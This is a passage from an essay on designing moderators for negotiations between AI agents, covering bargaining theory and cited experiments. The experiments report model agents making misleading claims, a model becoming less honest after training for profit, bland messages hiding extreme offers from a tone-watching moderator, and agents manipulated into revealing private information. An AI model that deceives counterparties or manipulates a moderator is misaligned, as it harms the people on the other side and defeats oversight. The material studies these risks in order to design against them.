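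The effect is easiest to see when a moderator splits the difference. Suppose each side's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000. Both submit a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average. Myerson and Satterthwaite, drawing on earlier work by Chatterjee and Samuelson, describe a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing its own strategy alone. The seller asks for two thirds of its value plus $250, and the buyer offers two thirds of its value plus about $83. A seller with a value of $400 therefore asks for about $517 and a buyer with a value of $600 offers about $483, so they miss a trade that would have created $200 of gains.

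With these strategies, the parties trade only if the buyer's value is at least $250 above the seller's. They complete only 56% of the worthwhile trades but get 84% of the possible gains, because the trades they miss are the least valuable ones. In this example, no procedure without a subsidy does better on average when the parties act strategically.

A moderator can remove the incentive to lie by subsidizing the trade. In the used-car example, where the seller's limit is $10,000 and the buyer's is $11,000, the moderator could charge the buyer the seller's reported limit and pay the seller the buyer's reported limit. Neither side could improve its own price by lying, but the moderator would have to contribute $1,000. When values range from $0 to $1,000, the smallest sufficient subsidy averages about $167 per negotiation, which is as much as the parties could expect to gain from trading. *Efficient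 Bilateral Trade* lists less costly ways around the theorem, but they need conditions such as many buyers and sellers.

The theorem only rules out a guarantee, so a particular negotiation can still end well. It also does not apply when the ranges don't overlap. If everyone knows that the seller would accept $10,500 and the buyer would pay it, the moderator can name that price. The X and Y market also differs from the theorem's exact case because it has two goods and no money. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) treats bargaining over two assets as a departure from the classical setting. The examples above show only that a party can exploit three particular rules for X and Y, not every possible rule.

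### How honest model bargainers are

Language models mislead each other, though they may not follow the strategies that theory predicts. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had pairs of agents running on the same model bargain without a moderator over ten cheap products, such as rice and soap. The agents had up to six rounds, and in each they submitted a price and a message at the same time. They traded at the average of their prices once the buyer's price was at least the seller's.

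In some negotiations, one agent knew both sides' limits, while the other knew only its own limit and a range for its opponent's. For these negotiations, GPT-5.2 rated the informed agent's honesty and the uninformed agent's credulity from 0 to 4. An honesty score of 1 meant making misleading but technically true claims, and 2 meant withholding information without lying. A credulity score of 2 meant evaluating claims critically, and 3 meant tending to trust them. In each cell below, the figure before the slash is for negotiations with an informed seller, and the figure after it is for those with an informed buyer.

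| Model | Informed agent's honesty | Uninformed agent's credulity | Informed agent's share of the gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09 / 1.02 | 2.58 / 2.59 | 29% / 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.04 / 1.01 | 2.28 / 2.61 | 28% / 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 2.25 / 2.35 | 33% / 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.13 / 1.26 | 2.31 / 2.51 | 41% / 33% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.25 / 1.23 | 2.48 / 2.69 | 42% / 35% |

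The informed agents made misleading statements more often than they lied outright. In one negotiation, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller that could have accepted $1.29 presented $1.95 as a "fair price". When neither agent knew the other's limit, as in most real negotiations, sellers scored between 0.96 and 1.35 for honesty and buyers between 1.45 and 1.81. The agents were also more sceptical in this condition, with credulity scores mostly below 2. A single judge gave all these scores, and it was also one of the models in the experiment.

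Dishonesty did not help the informed side, which got less than half of the gains with every model, although theory predicts that it will take most of them. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the informed agents' claims weren't credible enough to move the price, while the uninformed agents' ambitious offers moved it in their favour. They also attribute the uneven prices to deception combined with credulity, but that should have helped the informed side.

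A moderator may be easier to exploit than an opponent. An opponent can ignore a seller's claim about its costs and keep bidding low, but if a moderator puts that claim into a formula, it directly changes the proposal. In this experiment, however, a moderator would not have needed the claims. The seller's limit for rice was always between $1.20 and $2.10, and the buyer's between $2.10 and $3.00, so every pair could have accepted a price of $2.10.

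Training an agent for profit can make the problem worse. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to maximise its own gains as a seller, its honesty score fell by up to 0.72 points. In one version, the average price rose above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money. In some conditions, training one shared model to play both roles lowered the parties' combined gains by up to 14% of the amount available. In one such negotiation, the offers became extreme while the messages stayed bland and pleasant, so a moderator that watched only the tone would have missed the change. The researchers trained only one small model, with its reasoning switched off, and larger models might respond differently.

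### Warm agents and ruthless agents

A party can also influence a moderator through its manner. The best evidence for this comes from *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025), the MIT research that Realtid cites, which the journal PNAS published in 2026. People from dozens of countries wrote prompts for GPT-4o-mini agents, which then bargained with each other over a chair, a rental contract and a job. Another model rated how much each prompt emphasised warmth.

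Warm agents reached deals more often and made a better impression on the other side. In the rental and job negotiations, they also earned more points overall. But in negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents claimed less for themselves and dominant agents claimed more, so warmth helped mainly by preventing breakdowns. These findings are correlations across prompts, and people who wrote warm prompts may have given their agents better advice in other ways.

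A press release (GlobeNewswire, 2026) describes two of the agents. "The Art of the Deal" was told to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents routinely walked away from it, so it struggled to gain anything. "Therapist 2.0" was told to build rapport, then use everything it learned to get as much value as possible. It did well at both reaching deals and claiming value.

These results suggest two ways a moderator could help the wrong party. It might mistake the friendliness of an agent like Therapist 2.0 for honesty and accept its claims too readily. It might also protect a ruthless agent like The Art of the Deal from the consequences of its tactics by repeatedly persuading the other side not to walk away. The competition had no moderator, so both effects are inferences.

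A party can also write messages that manipulate a model into revealing private information, as happened to some agents in the competition. A moderator that holds both sides' private information would be an attractive target.

### Rules that make honesty pay

Some procedures remove the reason to lie, though models don't always respond as theory predicts. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays, so it can't do better than bidding its true value. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran 30 trials of such an auction with each of two models. One model bid its exact value in every trial. The other did so in only 3.3% of trials, but its bids were usually close, and the item went to the right bidder in every trial with both models. These small errors look more like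 imprecision than attempts to cheat.

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) studied markets in which five agents ranked five options, such as jobs or schools. Under the "Boston" rule, an agent can benefit from misreporting its ranking, and many did. Almost all rankings were truthful under two rules that make honesty the best strategy, one of which lets participants choose in a random order. "Top trading cycles" also makes honesty the best strategy, but under that rule Gemini 2.5 Flash was typically truthful in only 70% to 90% of cases. The agents knew everyone's preferences, which made misreporting as easy as possible.

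The incentives a moderator's rule creates therefore seem to affect how honest model parties are. A designer still has to test the rule on the models that will use it, since even a sound rule may confuse some of them. Auctions and matching also differ from a negotiation between two parties, where the theorem limits what any rule can achieve.

### Remedies and their costs

Reporting values only to the moderator keeps them from the other side, but B can still gain by telling the moderator that a Y is worth 60. The moderator also has to keep the reports out of its messages, and even then its proposals can reveal information.

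A seller can support a claimed value with an invoice, and a buyer can do so with a competing offer. Such evidence limits the size of a lie, but even a small lie can matter. Suppose the moderator can estimate each value from documents and accepts any claim within 10% of the true value. It would reject B's claim of 60, which is a third too high, but accept a claim of 89 from A, which is only 6% too low. A's claim would still more than double A's gain under the smaller-gain rule. Checking also takes time and exposes confidential records, and no document shows how much a principal wants a particular house.

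If either party can refuse the moderator's proposal, neither has to accept a loss, but a party can still gain by lying. After B lies about the value of Y, a moderator that maximises the Nash product offers A a gain of 80 instead of 175, and A would still accept.

A veto works better if the moderator fixes its proposal before hearing the parties' claims. In the example with values from $0 to $1,000, it could name a price of $500 and let each side privately accept or refuse. A false answer can't improve the price, so neither side gains by lying. The parties would make half of the worthwhile trades and capture 75% of the possible gains, compared with 84% under the best possible procedure. The moderator must not respond to a refusal with a better offer, because a party could then refuse a price it would accept in order to get a better one. A moderator that fixes its proposal in advance also can't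 adapt the deal to what the parties need.

### Fixed code for the binding price

A designer can also let models handle the conversation while ordinary code sets the price. Cognizant, a technology company, describes its own demonstration of this design in *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026), but reports no experiment comparing it with other methods.

In the demonstration, a consumer's agents look for a travel package and may discuss it with the sellers' agents, but any prices they mention are only informational. The arbiter, a program with fixed rules, receives the buyer's maximum price and the seller's minimum price under seal. No language model fills in these numbers. If U is the buyer's maximum or the catalogue price, whichever is lower, and S is the seller's minimum, the arbiter sets

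price = (U + S) / 2,

rounded down to a whole cent, provided that S is not above U. This price maximises the Nash product. With a maximum of $1,000, a minimum of $910 and a catalogue price of $1,050, the result is $955. If the buyer's maximum were $900, there would be no agreement. The consumer must approve an offer before any money moves.

Flattery and persistence don't affect the code, which always gives the same price for the same numbers. But the split is fair only if both sides report their true limits. If the seller's business sets its minimum at $980 instead of $910, the price rises to $990. If it sets the minimum above $1,000, it loses a sale that would have benefited both sides. Keeping the agents away from the numbers doesn't prevent this, because the business can put a false minimum into its own software. Cognizant acknowledges that the design has no safeguard against this. Apart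 from the catalogue price, the procedure is the split-the-difference game that Myerson and Satterthwaite analysed, so strategic businesses and buyers would be expected to misstate their limits in their own favour and miss some deals.

A buyer can also work out the seller's sealed limit from the price. If the buyer submitted a maximum of $1,000 and knows that the price is the midpoint of the two limits, a price of $955 reveals that the seller's minimum is 2 × 955 − 1,000 = $910. If the arbiter let the buyer decline and start again with a maximum of $912, the new price would be $911. A designer would have to restrict repeated attempts, which would somewhat disadvantage buyers who have genuinely changed their minds.

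The formula also covers only price, so it leaves out differences in quality, timing or cancellation terms that a moderator could explore in conversation. Users depend on whoever runs the arbiter, which Cognizant expects would have to be an outside company that both sides trust. How that company earns its money would matter, because Myerson and Satterthwaite show that, in the example with values from $0 to $1,000, a broker maximising its own profit would allow a trade only if the buyer's value exceeded the seller's by at least $500. This would block three quarters of the worthwhile trades. A fixed fee, paid whether or not the parties agree, would remove the incentive to block them.
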